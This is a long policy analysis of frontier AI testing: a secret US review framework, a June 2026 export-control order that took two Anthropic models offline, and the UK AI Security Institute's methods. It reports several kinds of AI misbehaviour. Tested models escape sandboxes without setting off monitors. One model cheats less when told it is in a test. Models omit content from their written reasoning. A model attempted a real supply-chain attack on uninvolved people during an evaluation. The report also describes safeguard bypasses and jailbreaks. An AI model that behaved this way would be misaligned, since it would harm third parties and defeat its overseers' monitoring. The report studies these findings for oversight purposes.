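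The framework leaves out open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model when it was tested, was four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. If that pattern holds, an ability that leads the government to review a closed model will appear in an open one about half a year later, with no review under the framework. CAISI can still test an open model after release, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

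### Secret tests and secret rules

Keeping the test itself secret makes sense. Like CAISI's PortBench, it would be much less useful if developers could train on its tasks. Publishing details of which attacks a model can carry out could also help criminals choose a model, and the test may draw on weaknesses that only intelligence agencies know about.

But much of the framework presumably concerns procedure. The administration could publish who takes part, what access they give and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. It has kept these rules private too, so companies that haven't seen them have to guess. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) described a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wanted the framework published, and argued that secrecy favored the large companies that had read the framework.

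The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

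In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the NSA's control, because the order has three departments build the benchmark together. The objection is still a good one, because if NSA testers used weak prompts or too little computing time, a dangerous model could score below the threshold, and neither the public nor independent scientists could find the error.

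The Federation proposes bringing in outside assessors who can work with classified material. The US government already sponsors research centers of this kind, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the nonprofit MITRE. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

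The Federation of American Scientists admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable. Time is scarce in a 30-day review, though, so the new assessor would probably do more good by checking the benchmark beforehand than by repeating the test on each model. Someone outside the NSA could then look for mistakes without the questions being made public.

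### A "morally binding" pact

In September the administration turned to the companies' own checks. After a White House meeting on September 29, Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", and called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of this or had previously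 promised to.

An auditor who reports to a company's board may find problems that government testers would miss in a month, because the auditor has longer to examine how the company works. But under the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues describe it, the reports go to the board, and the obligation is a moral one that officials cannot enforce. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later. Trump also planned to name someone to oversee the agreement and a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

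The day before the meeting, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, so self-policing can stop a release when a company decides it should.

### How far the frontier moves in a month

Other models improve while a review goes on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

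If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. With d = 3.6 and 30 days counted as one month, they grow by a factor of 2^(1/3.6), or about 21%, during a review of the maximum length. They would grow by 78% in the 90 days of the earlier draft and about a hundredfold in two years.

Cyber tasks are closer to what the order covers. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, using a stricter standard that requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. If the doubling time is rounded to five months, time horizons grow by about 15% in 30 days.

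| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 30 days | Growth in 90 days | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, largely software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 21% | 78% | about 100 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 16% | 56% | about 34 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 9% | 30% | 8 times |

AISI's two estimates are only three months apart, but they give very different results over two years. The newer one may already be too slow, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did significantly better than the trend predicted.

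The 21% describes improvement in the best models available, which comes in jumps when companies release new ones. A model under review stays the same unless its developer changes it, so it does not become 21% more capable or dangerous while the government tests it. The figure also does not show that the trend will continue. AISI describes its own curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

The growth rate of time horizons is also better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the trend to account for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, time horizons grow by about 19% to 24% in 30 days. But a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the time horizons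 by a factor of 2.3. Kinniment and colleagues report a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, so with an error of that size the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

Growth of 21% is small beside that uncertainty, so 30 days is not in itself too slow. Keeping the benchmark useful is harder. If METR's trend held, time horizons grew by roughly 47% during the 60 days agencies had to design it. Suppose the hardest tasks in the benchmark take an expert 40 hours. If cyber tasks followed METR's trend, the best public models' time horizon would rise from 27 to 40 hours in about two months, and they would then complete half of the hardest tasks. The order tells agencies to "maintain" the benchmark, but to do so they must write longer tasks every few months and find experts to try them out.

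### What changes after the test

The government reviews one version of a model, but the developer can keep changing it afterward, sometimes without new training. GPT-5.6 came with a setting that gives Sol more time to reason, and an "ultra" mode in which it divides work among several agents. On ExploitGym, a test of building software attacks, all three versions of GPT-5.6 improved as OpenAI had them reason more. A developer could therefore make a model better at hacking after a review by letting it use more computing power.

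Safeguards change as well. OpenAI wanted feedback from the limited preview partly so that it could reduce unnecessary blocks before the wide release. That is reasonable, since filters can stop honest security work, but it means the filters tested before a preview may be stricter than the ones that millions of customers get. Changes can also make a model safer. OpenAI says that when someone finds a new way past its safeguards, it reproduces the attack, works on a fix and adds the attack to its regular tests.

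The order does not provide for a second review after an update or define when a changed model counts as new. CAISI's separate agreements allow testing after release, but developers can leave those agreements. If a model changes every few weeks, officials would probably learn more from a short repeat test after each important update than from a single review three times as long.

### When the government had experts to check

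On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

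Governments learned of the weaknesses because the companies chose to tell them, but security agencies could then examine the claim themselves. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. After a US briefing, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

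Signals intelligence agencies have for decades employed cryptographers who can check a mathematical attack step by step. The claim that a model is safe to release is much harder to check, because it depends on everything the model might do with different tools, prompts and users. The NSA's expertise in codes and hacking will help with part of that work, but it doesn't replace experience in getting a frontier model to show its full ability.

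The discoveries also came from the companies' own tests of unreleased models, and the order lets developers decide when to give such a model to the government. According to a New York Times report relayed by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

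## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed the order setting up a voluntary review, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

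### From release to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic limited it to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity work.

Some officials were already uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations to use an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls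 before Fable 5 came out.

The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

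On Friday, June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

### Why a ban on foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

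Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, though not to lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the only sure way to comply at once was to turn the models off for everyone.

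Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. If so, the department used an export law to withdraw a product from Americans as well as foreigners.

The government's authority to issue the order is doubtful. The letter cited a rule against exports that could help military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence rule applies only to certain countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

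The essay also questions whether using a model is an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though someone could, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it.

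In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis more plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, and some of a model's answers might count as such information. A ban on all foreign access would then be justified only if the safeguards failed to block those answers, which was the fact in dispute. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

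### How serious was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws when its safeguards should have stopped it. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and previously known. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

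The two sides also disagree about how they dealt with each other. The table draws partly on anonymous sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

| Point in dispute | The government's account | Anthropic's account | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before launch | Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released Fable 5 anyway (Axios) | The government explicitly approved the release (Axios) | Any record of an approval |
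| Warning on June 12 | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them (Nolan) | The first call gave no details, only a demand to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes (Fox Business) | Records of the calls |
| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Nolan) | The company never refused to fix anything (Fox Business) | What each side proposed |
| Severity | The bypass opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model (Fox Business) | The bypass was narrow and gave no ability specific to Mythos (Anthropic) | Amazon's full report and the government's test results |

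Anthropic's best evidence is a comparison with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

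This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were easy, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could have done with the same bypass on harder targets. To find out, a tester would need to try the bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and GPT-5.5 can't. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no such ability, but its account includes no results from such a test, and the government hasn't published any either.

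Like Amazon, AISI got past the safeguards. On June 9, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, wrote that the team had developed a bypass for single questions within hours and extended it to some multi-step tasks over two more days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AISI had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found one, which is compatible with AISI's statement. AISI's result could have been more serious than Amazon's, but it is unclear whether it influenced the order.

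Officials also gave other reasons. Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source told Albergotti (2026) that officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company.

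These concerns need different remedies. A better filter would deal with Amazon's bypass, but it would not repair weak government systems or stop an approved organisation from misusing Mythos 5. Without knowing which concern was decisive, outsiders cannot tell whether the eventual fix addressed it.

### What CAISI contributed

Anthropic says that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it does not say how many of those hours were CAISI's. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision, even though it had apparently tested one of the models days earlier.

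Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different impression at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, and named CAISI. He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to issue an "is informed" letter.

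Kessler's testimony and Transformer's account can both be right if CAISI supplied test results and political officials then decided what they meant. A US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it saw that the issue needed attention. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which is enough time to confirm that a known bypass works but very little to find out what else it unlocks.

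On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick which evaluations the order relied on, who had prepared them, and whether he had judged other models by the same standard. They also asked what would get the order lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators were still pressing the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging a model's security risk (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

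### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Talks stalled two days later, but daily technical meetings continued. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made further fixes. If this account is accurate, government testers had far more influence on the repair than on the original decision.

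On June 26, Lutnick allowed around 100 organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also restored access for those organisations' foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. The order had barred some of Anthropic's staff from using the model for two weeks, while the company was trying to repair it. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* lists the NSA, which had been using the latest Mythos, among the users affected.

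Fable 5 stayed offline, although it has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes some sense because the approved list limited who could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the public. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but did not explain how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The main technical change that Anthropic has described is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 then passes the blocked request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to a single known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would work against a new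 one.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". The public has only Anthropic's account, because officials had paused CAISI's public reports. That account is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's reported rejection of the first fixes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted Anthropic to close one gap. If so, a shutdown of nearly three weeks looks like a severe response.

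### The conditions of June 30

Lutnick's letter listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*:

1. detect and address security risks associated with the models;
2. work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
3. tell the government about malicious activity.

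Commerce can reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. The commitments, as reported, contain no deadlines or measurable thresholds, so Commerce has broad discretion to decide whether Anthropic is complying.

Anthropic's public commitments are more detailed. It promised designated government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It also promised computing power for government testing and research, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments could help CAISI considerably, but they would also make the center more dependent on a company it is supposed to judge.

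The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. A government would still need its own testers to check the scores, especially when the developer assigned them.

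### Was the order political leverage?

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk". In March a judge blocked parts of that designation, and the government appealed.

Several critics connected this dispute to the June order. EFF, a digital rights group, called the export controls an extension of the administration's "war on Anthropic". According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic employees and industry experts allege Trump's model meddling is targeted*, some of the company's staff made a similar accusation. In CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order*, Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said the administration's known hostility to the company made him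 "a little skeptical". Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials called the controls a last resort. Another official said that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, so none posed the same risk. Two later events support the administration. It asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 the same month, which suggests that its worry about hacking was not just a pretext. The reported conditions of June 30 also include nothing about military use, where one would expect a concession if the administration had been trying to win the Pentagon dispute.

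But OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got a legal order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. The evidence does not establish a political motive, but it does show that personal distrust mattered, because officials complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" and said "They screwed us". Officials may be able to tell from a company's behavior on the phone whether it will fix a problem, but not how dangerous its model is.

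### Stopping a model and judging it

The episode shows that the US government can get a frontier model taken offline within hours, at least when an American company runs the model on servers it controls and chooses to obey. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied in under five hours. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, and this one did not stop American staff at Anthropic from using the models internally. It also came three days after the public release, so anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 had already had some time to do so.

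Another company might have gone to court, and might have won. But few developers would want to risk criminal penalties while a judge decided what "export" means. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. The power may therefore influence developers even if its legal basis is weak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warns that any future administration could use it against an inconvenient company without having to show harm.

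The charge that the government acted without a reliable technical process is also largely right, though it would go too far to say it had no process at all. Officials say they ran tests, and CAISI and the NSA reportedly found the first repair inadequate. Some of the evidence may be classified for good reasons. But the government published no standard for what counts as a dangerous bypass and no comparison with other models. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time of the shutdown.

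Acting before the evidence is complete can be sensible, since nobody can undo a cyberattack. A short emergency stop would be easier to defend if it came with a review date and a test the developer had to pass. The June 12 letter instead applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would have to make officials consider testers' findings before acting, and give the testers enough time to find out whether a bypass exposes a few old software flaws or everything the model can do.

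## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

Britain has almost the reverse of the American problem. Testers at its AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, but AISI could not have delayed the model's release because it has no legal power over any developer. It works through agreements with developers, which have let it examine unreleased models more closely than most governments can.

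### How Britain built a large testing team

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The institute took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak had launched earlier that year with an initial £100 million.

The government argued in the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, that it had to understand AI better before it could make good policy on it. The institute would study the most advanced models, including open ones, and supply "technical tools for governance and regulation", but leave the regulating to others. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers stressed national security and protecting people from crime, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

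AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and a budget of just under $90 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package of AI spending in October, and Ingham's *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (2026) lists £120 million for AISI as part of it. How much this adds to AISI's annual budget depends on the period it covers and whether it replaces existing funding. Over three years, it would come to £40 million a year.

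AISI grew quickly partly because it had money early. It could also pay specialists more than ordinary civil service rates and offer them work on unreleased frontier models, which few employers other than the developers can offer.

AISI also benefited from political backing and direct links to people in government who could act on its findings. Jade Leung, who played a leading part in building AISI's technical team, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. In September 2025, AISI also got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

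That route depended heavily on individuals. Leung stepped back from both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

### One pre-release test, step by step

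A good example of AISI's testing is its work on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The work was part of *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study AISI published on December 2. Developers commonly use one AI agent to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and often the reasoning text it writes while planning them, and tries to stop the agent before it does harm. AISI wanted to know how often a frontier model could get past such a monitor.

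AISI and the developer must first agree on access. In this case, AISI had a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, as the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

The testers then chose tasks and put the model in simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach and do. They made some weaker than others. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. A simulation lets testers study an escape without risking a real one, though a model may detect that its surroundings are artificial.

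To elicit the capability, the researchers told Mythos 5.2 to try to escape, so the test measured whether it could escape, not whether it would choose to. The model refused in 64% of all its test runs, even with the safeguards off, presumably because Anthropic had trained it to decline such requests. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it did make succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier.

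If Mythos 5.2 refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is a better guide to what an attacker could achieve after getting around the refusals, and the 16% figure to what would happen if someone simply asked. A developer could truthfully quote either, depending on whether it counted refusals. Both figures also describe the easiest conditions for escaping unnoticed, because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

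AISI tests safeguards separately, with the protections switched on. Fable 5 is the best recent example. After finding its first bypass, AISI's red team took two more days to extend it to some multi-step tasks. Those two days cover only one line of attack, and the testers may have had the model for longer, but two days is still a short time to judge a product that Anthropic was about to offer to the public.

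Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which decides what to fix and whether to release the model. The developer also writes the system card, which may list vulnerabilities that AISI found. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable do, but readers can't tell from a system card whether AISI found others or thought the fixes were good enough.

AISI can also publish its own account. Its December study came out at least three weeks after the release of Mythos 5.2, and it covers a newer model, codenamed DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not disclose whose model it was, probably because it had agreed to protect an unreleased product. That is a reasonable condition for early access, but it means the public learns of a worrying result without knowing which company to ask about it.

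### Testing with the Americans

Under a memorandum of understanding, AISI and CAISI share research and model testing. Splitting the work makes particular sense when time is short, as it was with Kimi K3. CAISI can also get help from American intelligence agencies, while AISI has the larger staff.

People in the United States can now learn more about their own country's models from AISI than from its American partner, CAISI. CAISI has published little about American models since officials paused its reports in June, while AISI's December study covers Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

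This is only possible because American developers choose to give AISI access to their models. If one of them objected to the December study, it could give AISI less access to its next model, and no British law would prevent that. There is no public sign that any developer has done this.

### When the model suspects a test

Some of the results have also become harder to interpret because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that the model puts into words from awareness that researchers can see only by examining its internal activity. Awareness would do no harm if the model behaved the same way regardless, which cheema calls evaluation invariance.

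In one of AISI's tests, the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance by giving it a chance to cheat or deceive. AISI therefore had very few runs in which the model had not considered this possibility. The figure does not show how often the model was sure it was being tested, or how often it changed its behavior.

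Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity review each transcript from an automated audit. A judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. 43% of transcripts scored six or more out of ten, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. So the two figures are compatible, and Anthropic's is arguably more troubling because it concerns what the model did. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

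A small experiment on Fable 5.2, the sister model of Mythos 5.2, gives some idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison uses only one environment.

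Suppose the rates are right, though, and a tester runs the model ten times. A model that cheats 34% of the time has about a 1.6% chance (0.66^10) of completing all ten runs without cheating, so a clean result would be strong evidence that the model doesn't cheat that often. But if the same model realises that it is in a test and cheats only 7% of the time, the chance rises to about 48% (0.93^10), and a clean result would be almost no evidence against a serious problem. The tester would need about 57 clean runs to be as confident as ten would make them at the 34% rate.

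Repeating a test on a model that suspects it is being tested helps only if the model sometimes misbehaves anyway. In the worst case for AISI, the model behaves well whenever it thinks it might be in a test. If that happened in 96 of 100 runs, only the other four would be informative.

Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic, or by comparing a model's behavior with and without a hint that it is being tested, as peralice did. They can also read the model's written reasoning, but this is getting less reliable. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that AISI estimated would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do this could also consider, without writing it down, whether it is being tested.

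AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result does not show how often they do this in ordinary use. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

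Evaluation awareness mainly makes reassuring results less reliable, such as a refusal, an honest answer, or a failure that might be deliberate. It affects capability tests differently, because a model that breaks into a simulated network can break into that network, whether or not it believed it was being tested.

### The incident in AISI's own testing

In July 2026 AISI had a security incident of its own. During a cyber evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that other people use. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

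On September 7 the minister for AI acknowledged the incident in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314). Narayan grouped it with incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported over the summer, and said existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented" them. AISI stopped all the relevant work, investigated and published the results. It is now restricting internet access more tightly, strengthening its sandboxes and monitoring evaluations in real time, which suggests its monitoring had been weaker before.

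AISI's investigators then reran the evaluation in simulation to find out why the model had done it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

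So a model that believes it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence of a problem, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. A developer might want to dismiss such behavior because the model knew nobody would get hurt, but their advice seems right, given that the people in July were real. It also puts testers in the awkward position of taking bad results seriously while being cautious about good ones.

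The incident is embarrassing for an institute that advises others on safe development, but it is not a reason to stop testing, because finding out how dangerous a model is requires giving it some room to act. The incident does show that someone should check AISI's own work, and that stricter security will take up some of the time and staff AISI would otherwise spend on tests. AISI reported the incident openly, when a less scrupulous organisation might have kept it quiet.

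### What voluntary access cannot secure

In 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite what companies had agreed at Bletchley Park. The committee wanted the government to name the developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Access has improved since then. In a more recent debate, transcribed by Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic with Mythos. "Engaged" could mean anything from a long test to a few meetings, but AISI does seem to have gained access to the companies without a law requiring it.

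The fullest account of what is still missing is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November 18 report (HC 689) by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. Its inquiry opened in October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who said they had left over safety concerns, followed by current staff from four large companies and then AISI.

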